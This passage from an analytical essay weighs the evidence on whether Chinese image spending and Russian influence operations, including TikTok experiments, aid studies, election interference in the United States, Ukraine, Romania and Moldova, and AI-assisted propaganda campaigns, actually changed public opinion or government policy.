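Yakovlev's career also supports Nye's argument less clearly than Nye suggests. After his year at Columbia, he went back to work as a party propagandist and wrote books very hostile to the United States. He then spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, where he got to know Gorbachev during Gorbachev's 1983 visit. Columbia may have given him doubts that took twenty-five years to surface, but his time in Canada or the failures he saw at home may have mattered more. One of his fellow exchange students, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer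 who went on to a senior career in Soviet intelligence. Historians remember Yakovlev because he later worked closely with Gorbachev, and a student picked out for his later importance is little evidence of how the exchange affected the others.

Brooks and Wohlforth make a good point against English, that reformist ideas had circulated in Moscow since the 1960s but had little effect on policy until economic decline made them useful. Economic pressure may therefore have determined which advisers a leader listened to. But the economy was already in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and neither loosened Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. Decline probably explains why the Politburo wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but the beliefs of Gorbachev and his advisers better explain why he let Eastern Europe go instead of keeping it by force and cutting costs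 elsewhere.

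## China's spending on its image abroad

In 2007 the Chinese government under Hu Jintao began a large campaign to make foreigners think better of China. Xi Jinping enlarged it after he became leader in 2012. Chinese officials call it a "discourse war", according to the Hoover Institution's *Media* (2019). The campaign is a better test of whether a state can buy attraction than the American case, because the Chinese government chose and paid for what it built, while the US government does not control most of what attracts people to the United States.

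### What Beijing built

*China's Soft-Power Push* (Shambaugh, 2015) described the main parts of the campaign eight years after it began. China had 475 Confucius Institutes in 120 countries, which teach Chinese language and culture, usually on a foreign university's campus. They outnumbered Germany's much older Goethe-Instituts by about three to one. Xinhua, the state news agency, had 170 bureaus and sold its reports more cheaply than the Western agencies did, above all in developing countries. State television opened production centres in Nairobi and Washington in 2012. Its foreign service, now called China Global Television Network (CGTN), broadcasts in seven languages. The government also gave foreign students about 20,000 scholarships a year, ran short courses for foreign officials and paid for politicians to visit.

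Xinhua describes its strategy as building ships and "borrowing a boat", according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2023). The ships are China's own outlets, and the borrowed boats are foreign outlets that already have an audience, such as Western social media platforms, or newspapers that run Xinhua stories and paid Chinese supplements.

Shambaugh also counts money for roads, ports and factories, and adds up pledges of $1.41 trillion, more than thirteen times the cost of the Marshall Plan in today's money. But $1.25 trillion of that was a promise to invest abroad by 2025, and investors mostly want what they are buying, such as the copper from a mine. Such money is also hard power under Nye's definition. Tábor and Jenne, in *Stretching the 'Soft Power' Concept from Washington to Beijing*, trace how writers on China came to call trade, investment and aid soft power, until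 the term covered almost everything short of armed force. A hospital can still win goodwill that outlasts the payment for it, so it makes sense to ask whether Chinese projects make people like China, but less sense to count their full cost as spending on propaganda.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

Most accounts of the campaign put its cost at $10 billion a year. The figure comes from Shambaugh's essay, where he writes that nobody knows the true amount but that "analysts estimate" an external propaganda budget of around $10 billion. He does not name the analysts or explain how they reached that estimate.

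As people repeated the $10 billion estimate, they stated it with more certainty and applied it to more kinds of spending. *The Economist* attributed it to Shambaugh himself. He had applied it only to "external propaganda", but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) then described it as the cost of a plan that included foreign-language media, Confucius Institutes, exchanges, cultural festivals and more aid. In a later guide, CFR repeated the $10 billion but acknowledged that the spending is hard to determine.

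Other estimates are much lower, but they count different things. The Atlantic Council says that China has spent over $1.5 billion a year on propaganda since 2008. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) cites $6.6 billion that Beijing set aside for overseas state media in 2009. The two figures would roughly agree if Beijing spent that sum over about four years, but this is a guess. CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, puts spending on CGTN alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*. A cautious estimate for the media campaign would therefore be in the low billions, and $10 billion is plausible only if it includes much besides media.

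The amount China spent affects how badly the campaign seems to have done. Shambaugh compares the $10 billion with the $666 million that the State Department spent on public diplomacy in 2014, a ratio of fifteen to one. But the American figure leaves out Voice of America and its sister stations, which a separate agency ran. If we add the stations and use the lower Chinese estimate, the two countries may have spent similar amounts.

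Shambaugh thinks China got very little for its money. In BBC polls, positive views of China's influence fell by 14 percentage points between 2005 and 2014, while its spending was growing. He concludes that soft power "cannot be bought" and that a country with a repressive political system will struggle to earn it. He may be right about the effect of repression, but judging whether the propaganda worked requires comparing people who saw it with people who did not.

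### Two videos in 19 countries

In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and American government videos in an experiment. To show people a fair sample of what each government broadcasts, they collected 19,791 video segments from CGTN and 1,117 videos from Share America, a State Department outlet. They then randomly assigned 6,276 people in 19 countries, about 330 in each country, to four groups. One group watched two Chinese videos, one on politics and one on the economy. Another watched two American videos on the same subjects, a third watched one video from each country, and a control group watched nature films.

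Afterwards, participants said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American type of political system for their own country. SCCEI's *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a summary from another Stanford centre, reports that 16% of the control group preferred the Chinese system, compared with 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by 8 percentage points. Among people who saw one video from each side, support for the Chinese system rose by only 6 percentage points.

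The rise from 16% to 54% is very large for a few minutes of television, but the way the answers were counted makes it look larger. People answered on a six-point scale, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covered the experiment. The scale has no midpoint, so someone who moves from 3 to 4 counts as having switched preference. Mattingly and colleagues describe the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Many people probably had no strong view and changed their answer only slightly.

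The Chinese messages were not necessarily better than the American ones. In the control group, 84% already preferred the American system, so the American videos could win over only the remaining 16%, and they won over half of them. The Chinese videos raised preference for China's system by 38 percentage points out of a possible 84, slightly less than half. In the group that saw both, more than five people could move towards China for every one who could move towards the United States, so China would have gained ground even if both countries' videos were equally persuasive.

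Many respondents also knew little about China. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023) reports that 43% of the control group thought China had a democratic political system and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. China seems to persuade people best when it talks about its achievements. The videos mainly persuaded people that the Chinese government is competent and delivers growth, and they worked best in Africa and Latin America. The Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Propaganda Machine* also credits Beijing with making people aware of China's economic transformation, but judges the wider effort only partly successful.

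The researchers told all of the participants to watch, but outside an experiment people choose what they watch. Incerti and colleagues report an earlier finding that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. If one adult in fifty watched enough CGTN to be as affected as the participants were, support for the Chinese system would rise by 38 points among those viewers but by less than one point in the country as a whole. This estimate also assumes that the effect lasts, which the experiment did not test.

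### Influencers and state media on an imitation TikTok

Incerti and colleagues built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes, to find out what happens when people can scroll away. Some feeds mixed entertainment with videos from Chinese state media. Others mixed it with videos by pro-China influencers, who make cheerful films about Chinese cities, food or technology. A third set contained only unrelated videos. Most participants could skip videos, but a fifth had to watch everything.

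Among viewers who could skip the videos, influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to about one person in five moving up a step. State media videos lowered it by 0.09 points. Viewers watched both kinds for about the same time, so boredom does not explain the difference.

The influencer and state media videos also differed in content, however. The most persuasive influencer videos showed electric cars, high-speed trains and modern skylines, or claimed that China has no homelessness. The state media videos that did the most harm to China's image included footage of the foreign ministry attacking American tariffs and of Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. Americans may have reacted to what the videos showed rather than to who made them, and Incerti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Content may also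 explain why state media did so well in the 19-country experiment, where the videos promoted China's system and participants were asked about systems.

The influencers' videos cast doubt on the idea that Beijing is buying attraction. Some influencers have accepted free trips to China, and outsiders can't tell whether the state pays them. But TikTok pays popular accounts, and Incerti and colleagues estimate that the median influencer in their sample earned $400 to $800 a month this way. The videos that improved China's image may have cost the Chinese government almost nothing, while the ones it paid for made that image worse.

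At the end of the study, the researchers invited participants to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Neither kind of video changed how many signed. The petition was the study's only measure of behaviour, and an imperfect one, since people can admire Chinese trains and still condemn a massacre. But the rise in favourability would not have helped a government that wanted to quiet its critics.

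### Do people near Chinese projects like China more?

China's aid reaches people who never watch CGTN. Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, combined opinion surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of Chinese and American projects. China may build where people already like it or where they are poor, so they could not simply compare people near a project with people far away. Instead, they compared places where projects were complete with places where projects were planned, as the supplementary materials describe.

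Suppose 60% of people far from any project approve of China, compared with 55% near planned sites and 54% near finished ones. Approval is 6 points lower near finished projects than far from any project, but it is already 5 points lower near sites where nothing has been built, so the finished projects account for only 1 point of the gap. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences.

Blair and colleagues found that Chinese aid did not raise support for China and may have lowered it, while American aid appeared to raise support for the United States. They also found that Chinese projects increased support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers. *Effects of Aid Attributes on Public Support*, a survey experiment in Kenya by Filcan, Huang and colleagues, found that Chinese aid was less popular than World Bank projects, although the researchers had expected Kenyans to think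 well of it.

Wellner, Dreher and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?* They used Gallup polls from 126 countries between 2006 and 2017, along with the exact dates on which Chinese projects began and ended, to see whether opinion moved when a project finished. They also used changes in how much money China had available to lend, which do not depend on public opinion in any one borrowing country. In the paper's 2022 version, they estimated that one more completed project raised support for the Chinese government by over 3 points at first, but by only 0.2 points in the longer run.

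The two studies may both be right, because comparing people near a project with people farther away would miss a gain that the whole country shared. Someone who lives beside a new road deals with dust, with contractors who bring in their own workers, and perhaps with officials who want a bribe. Isaksson and Kotsadam found in 2018 that local corruption was more widespread around Chinese project sites in Africa. Someone in the capital only sees the president open the road on television. According to Wellner and colleagues, the gains were in Africa, in countries already friendly to China, and in countries that swing between camps at the United Nations. They also found that in the longer run support was weaker close to the projects.

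African leaders have been keener on China than their publics. Philip Roessler, one of the three researchers on the African study, wrote for Reset DOC (2019) that heads of state had embraced aid that comes without political conditions. In 2018 Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, said he preferred Chinese money for this reason, while Western donors were criticising his government's human rights record. This is influence by the direct route, but the attraction is the terms of the loan.

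### Labubu dolls and electric cars

China's image has recovered since 2023, and the Pew Research Center reported in July 2026 that most of the publics it surveyed now prefer China to the United States. Huang (2026), in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, gives some of the credit to Chinese products that people like for their own sake, including Labubu dolls, the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, the film *Ne Zha 2* and electric cars. He also mentions "Chinamaxxing", a fashion among young Westerners for drinking hot water and following other Chinese habits. But he attributes more of the change to the decline in America's image. In Gallup's polls for 2025, a median of 36% of people approved of China's leadership, and slightly more disapproved.

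The TikTok experiment is the best evidence that such products improve opinion of China, because it compared otherwise similar people and the videos of cars and trains did well. No comparable result exists for the dolls or the game. Their success coincided with American tariffs and aid cuts, so their effect on opinion can't be separated from the effect of those policies using polls. Products can also make a country less popular, since a cheap electric car that pleases its buyer can frighten workers at the local car plant. Mazzocco reports that Yu Xie and Yongai Jin found Chinese investment in a country was associated with better opinions of China, while Chinese exports were associated with worse ones.

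The same could happen with artificial intelligence. Chatbots from the Chinese company DeepSeek won many foreign users in 2025, but people can use a chatbot every day without thinking about where it comes from, and anyone who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen is reminded of Chinese censorship. Download figures don't measure opinions of China, so crediting DeepSeek with improving China's image would require a poll that compares its users with similar non-users.

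China's recent gains in popularity may not last. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asians every year whether they would side with China or the United States if they had to choose. 50.5% chose China in 2024, 47.7% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Among China's neighbours, its territorial claims seem to outweigh the appeal of its products. Only 42% of Filipinos call China a reliable partner.

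### Why countries drop Taiwan

One of Beijing's main goals is to get other governments to stop recognising Taiwan, so recognition is a good test of whether China's spending on its image changes what governments do. It is also easy to measure, because a government either recognises Taiwan or does not, and the date of any switch is public. Ten countries switched from Taipei to Beijing between December 2016, when São Tomé and Príncipe did, and January 2024, when Nauru did, leaving Taiwan with twelve diplomatic partners.

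China's popularity is a poor explanation for when countries switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China. Between 2008 and 2016, while Xinhua and the Confucius Institutes were expanding, only the Gambia broke with Taiwan, in 2013, and it waited more than two years for China to accept it. Taiwan's president in those years, Ma Ying-jeou, had an informal truce with Beijing under which neither side recruited the other's diplomatic partners. The switches resumed after Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusted, succeeded him. China was willing to recruit again, and nothing suggests that opinions of Chinese culture had changed in São Tomé, one of the countries that switched.

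Governments that switched recognition from Taiwan to China usually gave financial reasons. When Honduras switched in 2023, its foreign minister said that the country was deeply in debt and that Taiwan had not agreed to increase its aid. Costa Rica switched in 2007, and a court later forced its government to publish the terms, which included a Chinese promise to buy $300 million of Costa Rican bonds. Costa Rica is a strong case for payment as the reason for a switch, because the public had not known about the bonds and so gratitude for them cannot have put pressure on the president.

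Paraguay's farmers would like to sell more beef and soya to China, and in the 2023 election the main opposition candidate offered to review relations with Taiwan. He lost to a candidate who promised to keep them. But Taiwan pays for projects in Paraguay too, so interests can also work in its favour, and its remaining diplomatic partners are no better evidence of attraction than China's new ones.

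### Votes on Xinjiang and Hong Kong

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate about Xinjiang, the region where China had detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in large numbers. Indonesia, Pakistan, Senegal and Qatar, all with Muslim majorities, voted with China. Indonesian Muslim groups had protested about the Uyghurs outside the Chinese embassy in Jakarta, so public sympathy, if it had any effect, should have pushed Indonesia to vote for the debate.

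Three of the 17 votes against China came from Honduras, the Marshall Islands and Paraguay, which recognised Taiwan at the time and so had less to lose. Two years earlier, 53 countries had endorsed China's national security law for Hong Kong in the same council, and 27 had criticised it. Many of the 53 owed China money, but many were also authoritarian states with protesters of their own, so they had reason to defend the principle that countries should not interfere in each other's affairs, whether or not China paid them.

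In *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (2013), Flores-Macías and Kreps found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China between 1992 and 2006 were more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Aid is harder to interpret, because China may be rewarding votes that it already had, in which case aid and votes would be correlated even if aid had never changed a vote. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Dreher and colleagues found that foreign policy was the main influence on which African countries received Chinese aid in the strict sense. China gave more to those that voted with it and less to those that recognised Taiwan.

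### Closed institutes and restricted apps

The Confucius Institutes provoked governments to act against China more clearly than any other part of the campaign. At a conference in Portugal in 2014, the head of the Chinese agency that ran them had pages mentioning Taiwan torn out of the programme. Professors in the United States and Canada argued that the institutes threatened academic freedom, and Stockholm University decided to close the one it hosted. In 2018 the US Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for Chinese teaching at universities with a Confucius Institute. Universities that had to choose gave up the institute, and the number in the United States fell from about 100 in 2019 to fewer than five by 2023.

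The Confucius Institutes may well have improved China's image. *Grassroots Image Management* (2019), a working paper by Brazys and Dukalskis for AidData, a research lab in Virginia that tracks Chinese projects, found that news coverage of China was more positive in places with an active institute. But the improvement was local and mild. When legislators in Washington turned to the institutes, they were concerned about espionage and censorship, so favorable local coverage was little help. Relations between the two governments were also getting worse for other reasons, which made the institutes partly a convenient target. Still, answering to a Chinese ministry made them easier to attack than ordinary language schools would have been.

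Popular Chinese products have fared little better with governments. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress and oppose a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell. So many called that they jammed the phone lines, but the House committee considering the bill approved it that day by 50 votes to 0. Users had an effect later, when President Trump, who believed that TikTok had helped him with young voters, repeatedly put off enforcing the law. Even so, a mostly American group of investors took over TikTok's American service in January 2026. DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025, and within weeks Italy had blocked it and Australia had banned it from government devices. People who like a Chinese app want to keep using it, but few of them care whether China gets its way on other issues.

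Canada comes closest to an exception. The share of Canadians who call China a reliable partner rose from 14% in 2022 to 44% in 2026, and in January 2026 the government agreed to let in a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff. But China cut its duties on Canadian canola in exchange. American tariffs had given Canadians a reason to look for other customers and made China look better by comparison, so opinion and policy probably both changed in response to Washington.

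### Separating attraction from money

Studies of aid cannot separate attraction from financial dependence, even when a researcher can find a loan that came about by chance. The loan makes the public more grateful and the finance minister more dependent, and either effect could lead to a later vote in China's favour.

Television might show whether China's spending on its image changes what governments do. Since 2015 a Chinese company, StarTimes, has installed satellite equipment in thousands of African villages. If it reached some villages earlier than others for engineering reasons, a researcher could compare opinion in the two groups, as Kern and Hainmueller did in East Germany, where hills around Dresden blocked West German television. The researcher could then check whether members of parliament from the early villages voted differently from the others on, say, a Chinese port.

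She would also have to leave out votes on resolutions about Palestine, trade and development, because China has long agreed with most developing countries on these issues and does not need to persuade them.

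## Russian influence operations and the idea of sharp power

Russia has less money than China to spend on its image abroad, and much of its influence work does not try to improve that image. When someone working for Russia poses online as an American and attacks an American politician, this wins Russia no admiration, because readers don't know that Russia is involved. But it may help to change who governs the United States and therefore what the government does.

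### A new name for manipulation

The term "sharp power" comes from *Sharp Power* (2017), a report by the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation funded mainly by the US Congress. In its introduction, Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig argue that analysts had been wrong to treat Chinese and Russian work in foreign media, universities and think tanks as attempts at soft power. They say this work relies on distraction and manipulation, and they call it "sharp" because it pierces the target country's information environment.

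Accounts of sharp power describe different aims for Russia and China. Russian officials decided that they did not need to make their own system appealing if they could make democracy look worse. The Chinese government mostly wants to hide its policies from view and discourage critics. Both governments keep foreign media and organisations out of their own countries while taking advantage of the openness of democracies.

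Walker and Ludwig also reject popularity as the measure of success. Polls show that Russia and China are not popular in the democracies, so anyone who thinks the two governments want to be liked will conclude that they are failing. This is a fair point about Russia, since a campaign to make Poles distrust the European Union could succeed even if Poles still disliked Moscow. But Walker and Ludwig offer no other measure. Their partners in Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia listed what the two governments did without estimating its effects. Jacek Kucharczyk, who covered Poland, attributed the decline of its democracy mainly to local causes and found that Russian propaganda was often hard to distinguish from the speeches of home-grown populists.

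### Where openness draws the line

Nye accepted the term "sharp power" and, in a column for the Taipei Times (2018), proposed truth and openness as the line between it and soft power. He argued that open broadcasts by Xinhua in another country are soft power and that democracies should accept them. But when China Radio International secretly backs 33 radio stations in 14 countries, listeners cannot take into account who paid for what they hear, so their choice is not fully voluntary.

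Nye judges sharp power by conduct, while the Endowment's definition depends largely on which government is acting. Radio Free Europe's CIA funding was still secret in 1965, so by Nye's test its broadcasts to Poland that year were close to sharp power, even if every bulletin was accurate. The Endowment would not count the station, because it wrote its definition for authoritarian states.

The example also shows that "truth and openness" are separate tests, since a station can hide its owner and report accurately, or name its owner and lie. Nye does not say which matters more. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted in Majalla, he concedes that all persuasion involves choosing how to frame information, and says that framing becomes coercion only when it shades into deception. Reasonable people will disagree about when that happens.

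Some of the Endowment's own cases count as soft power under Nye's distinction. In 2016, shortly after Slovakia's president met the Dalai Lama, the Chinese embassy and the Confucius Institute at a Slovak university put on an exhibition called "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet". It was propaganda, but the embassy sponsored it openly. In Poland, editors of local websites republished stories from Russian state media for their own reasons. Their readers do not know where the stories came from, but the editors may sincerely believe them.

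Nye thinks student exchanges are among the best sources of soft power, but in the Asia Times printing of his column (2018) he says they can become sharp power if a government uses visas to punish critics. Secrecy can also harm the reputation of the government that relies on it. According to Nye's essay, Australians were warming to China until reports of its meddling in their politics set its standing back considerably.

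### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The best-known Russian operation came from the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin. Its staff ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans, including gun owners, Black activists and Texan separatists. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages advertised opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston at the same time, and people turned up for both.

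Investigators and researchers broadly agree that the company favoured Donald Trump, tried to persuade disaffected liberals to vote for a minor party or stay at home, and tried to deepen existing divisions. Separately, according to the special counsel Robert Mueller, Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic officials and passed them to WikiLeaks.

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election. Both figures count everyone whose feed contained at least one post, including people who scrolled past it.

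### What was in 1,496 Twitter feeds

Eady and colleagues could go further because they had both the feeds and the opinions of the same people. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and just before the November election, and afterwards asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts in all, and checked them against Twitter's list of Russian accounts.

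About 15 of the 1,496 respondents, or 1%, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Most of the posts reached respondents through retweets by people they followed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts.

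Most of the posts went to the people who were least useful to Moscow. Strong Republicans, who were going to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's views in April and October on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, and on how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions, come to see the candidates as further apart, or become more likely to vote for him. The best estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

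That interval matters more than the best estimate, because Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin by only 0.77 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Michigan by 0.23, and she needed all three. (Eady and colleagues call Wisconsin Trump's closest win, but Michigan was closer.) The top of the interval, 0.78 points, is slightly larger than each of these margins, but it applies only to Twitter users, about one American adult in five. Even if the true effect was that large and every vote it moved went from Clinton to Trump, changing the gap between them by two votes, the gap would have moved by only about 0.78 × 0.21 × 2, or 0.33 points. That is less than half of Clinton's deficit in Wisconsin, so the Twitter posts alone very probably did not elect Trump.

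The study leaves other possibilities open. It did not assign posts at random, and it measured which posts appeared in users' feeds but not which ones they read. It also covered only the text of posts on one platform. Facebook had about three and a half times as many American users, and the stolen emails reached voters mainly through ordinary news coverage, which the study counts as domestic media. Very few undecided voters had many Russian posts in their feeds, so the study provides little evidence of how heavy exposure would have affected them.

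Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which would weaken their trust in elections, but they didn't measure this. Such an effect would fit the aim that Walker and Ludwig ascribe to Moscow, but the campaign did not bring Russia friendlier policies. In the summer of 2017 Congress responded to the interference with new sanctions and made it harder for Trump to lift the old ones. The House passed the bill by 419 votes to 3 and the Senate by 98 to 2.

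### Russian television in Ukraine

The evidence that Russian media changed votes is better for Ukraine, where the source was openly pro-Russian. Russian analogue television spilled over the border, and because of the terrain, some Ukrainian settlements received a good signal while their neighbours received none, much as hills kept West German television out of Dresden. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) uses precinct results and a survey to compare the two groups in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea.

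Russian television "substantially increased" average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates, according to Peisakhin and Rozenas. It did so by changing people's minds, not only by getting existing supporters to the polls. People in areas that had previously backed pro-Russian candidates were more likely to be won over, while those hostile to Russia either did not change their views or moved further away.

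The overall result therefore depends on who is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian television wins the pro-Russian side 10 votes from every 100 sympathisers who can receive it and loses it 5 from every 100 opponents. In a district where 70% are sympathisers, that side gains 7 points and loses 1.5, a net gain of 5.5. Where only 30% are sympathisers, it gains 3 and loses 3.5, a net loss of 0.5. In both districts, sympathisers and opponents end up further apart. Peisakhin and Rozenas found an average effect in Russia's favour because they studied a region that had historically leaned towards Russia. The same broadcasts would probably have failed around Lviv in the west.

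In East Germany, by contrast, foreign television had helped the home government, probably because viewers there mostly wanted entertainment, while Ukrainians near the border were watching news about a nearby war. Like the Ukrainians who sympathised with Russia, Twitter users who received Russian posts already leaned towards the side Russia favoured, but a few posts a day among more than a hundred others is much less exposure than an evening of television.

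Russian television persuaded some Ukrainians to vote for the opposition, but it did not win over the government. In June 2014 the new president, Petro Poroshenko, signed the trade agreement with the European Union that Moscow had worked to prevent.

### Threats, promises and secret money

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, found 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) took sides in another country's election, about one in every nine competitive national elections. The United States was responsible for 81 of the 117, and nearly two-thirds of the 117 were secret. Levin has since added more cases, bringing the total to over 180, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*.

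Levin estimated the effect by adding a variable to a standard model that predicts the governing party's vote share from economic growth, its previous result, the number of parties and similar factors. The variable was 1 if a great power had helped the governing party, −1 if it had helped a challenger, and 0 otherwise. Across 698 elections, help increased the supported side's vote share by about 3 percentage points. A swing of that size from winner to loser would have been enough to reverse seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012.

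Open interventions added about 5.4 points and secret ones about 2.3, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Levin concludes that open interventions work better. He sensibly argues that secrecy limits how much money a government can send, and that a threat or promise to voters has no effect unless they hear it. But the difference is less certain than he suggests, because the estimates have standard errors of 2.3 and 1.4 points, and a gap of about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

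Levin's own account also gives a reason to doubt that openness caused the gap. Great powers usually coordinate with the party they are helping, and they choose secrecy when that party warns that open help would cause a backlash. In Thailand in 1969, the side that Washington was funding insisted that a leak would destroy it. Secret interventions therefore happen in places less friendly to the intervening power, and might have done even worse in the open.

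The 3-point estimate has a similar problem. If great powers mostly helped candidates who were about to win, the model would credit the interventions with votes that the candidates would have won anyway. Levin replies that likely winners refuse help, because it brings obligations, and that likely losers don't get it. He also compared elections with interventions to similar elections without them, and the effect became slightly larger. But the comparison relied on measures such as economic growth, which don't capture a candidate's momentum in the last weeks. The separate estimate for Soviet and Russian interventions was 3.3 points, but with as few as 22 cases it was not statistically significant.

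Levin's evidence for openness is weak support for attraction, because much of what great powers do openly is hard power. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* describes the Yugoslav election of 2000, when Washington promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost. His opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, won in the first round with 51.7%. Levin estimates that without American help Koštunica would have had 46.5% and Milošević 43.4%, forcing a second round that Milošević might have stolen. Yugoslavs could have wanted an end to sanctions without liking the United States.

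In the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, an interview from late 2025, Levin says that more than 30% of interventions since the Cold War have included public threats or promises. In October 2025, for example, Trump made a $20 billion support package for Argentina depend on the success of President Javier Milei's party, which then won the midterm elections. Levin finds that in a country's first competitive elections, foreign help hurts the preferred side by about 6.7% on average, because local politicians do not yet know what kind of help to ask for. He also says that successful interventions are followed by more cooperation with the country that intervened. If that holds up, it is one of the few findings in this field about what a government did after an election.

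### Romania's annulled election

For most of Romania's presidential campaign, polls put Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who admired Vladimir Putin, far behind. On 24 November 2024, after a surge of videos on TikTok, he won the first round with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* summarises the grounds as covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal campaign financing. The evidence is stronger for some of these grounds than for others.

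The online campaign and the money are the better-documented parts. Declassified papers from Romania's security council described thousands of TikTok accounts that became active together shortly before the vote, and one user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

The claim that Russia ran the campaign is weaker. The papers compared its methods to Russian ones in Ukraine and Moldova, but published no proof of who had directed it. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the mainstream National Liberal Party, which was running its own candidate. Moscow denied involvement. A Russian operation remains plausible,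 and intelligence services may know more than they published, but similar methods are poor evidence for cancelling an election.

The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, asked its legal advisers, the Venice Commission, when a court may invalidate an election. The commission's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) says that courts may do so only under strict conditions, but it does not examine the facts of the Romanian case. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the commission's warning that cancelling elections could make voters mistrust the courts and stop turning out. The news site Romania Insider, not the commission, judged that the Romanian ruling breached most of the commission's principles.

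Nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. In the first round of the rerun in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing, another nationalist, George Simion, promised to bring him into government and won 41%. The two men had taken about 37% between them the previous November, so the nationalist vote grew even though voters had heard about the manipulation for months. The TikTok campaign may therefore have done more to decide which nationalist came first than to create demand for one. The comparison is rough, because anger at the annulment probably also added to Simion's vote.

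Simion lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, who won about 54%. He then asked the court to annul that result too, alleging interference by France and Moldova, but the judges refused. Cancelling one election over foreign interference gives losing candidates in later elections a reason to allege it.

### Moldova in 2025

In Moldova, a small country between Romania and Ukraine, there was more evidence of Russian activity, but the outcome was calmer. Much of the activity consisted of paying people. Before a referendum on joining the European Union in October 2024, police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had paid about 130,000 people to vote against joining. The measure passed with barely more than 50% of the vote. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network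 that offered money for posting pro-Russian messages, and police arrested 74 people whom they accused of planning riots with Russian help.

Moldova's pro-European governing party won that election with about 50% of the vote and kept its majority. As in Romania, the authorities stopped some candidates from standing, barring two pro-Russian parties only days before the vote. But they acted under funding rules before anyone had voted, so no court had to annul a result. The government had also spent years telling voters about Shor's payments, while Romanians heard of the TikTok campaign only after the first round.

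The Russian effort in Moldova fell short, but the referendum was so close that the payments could still have moved the result by several points. Whatever the payments achieved, buying votes is hard power rather than persuasion, even when done in secret.

### AI-written campaigns in the field

AI systems have removed one of the Internet Research Agency's main costs, which was paying people to write. AI developers publish reports on accounts they have closed, and most of the campaigns in these reports have reached small audiences. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that an operation probably based in Russia had used ChatGPT to write German posts supporting the far-right Alternative for Germany in that year's federal election. The operation's Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers and its X account had about 27,000 followers.

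Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a commercial service that used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude also decided when each persona should comment on or share a post. The personas exchanged messages with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic noted that the operator seemed to want long-running contact more than large audiences, so view counts may understate how well the service met its aims.

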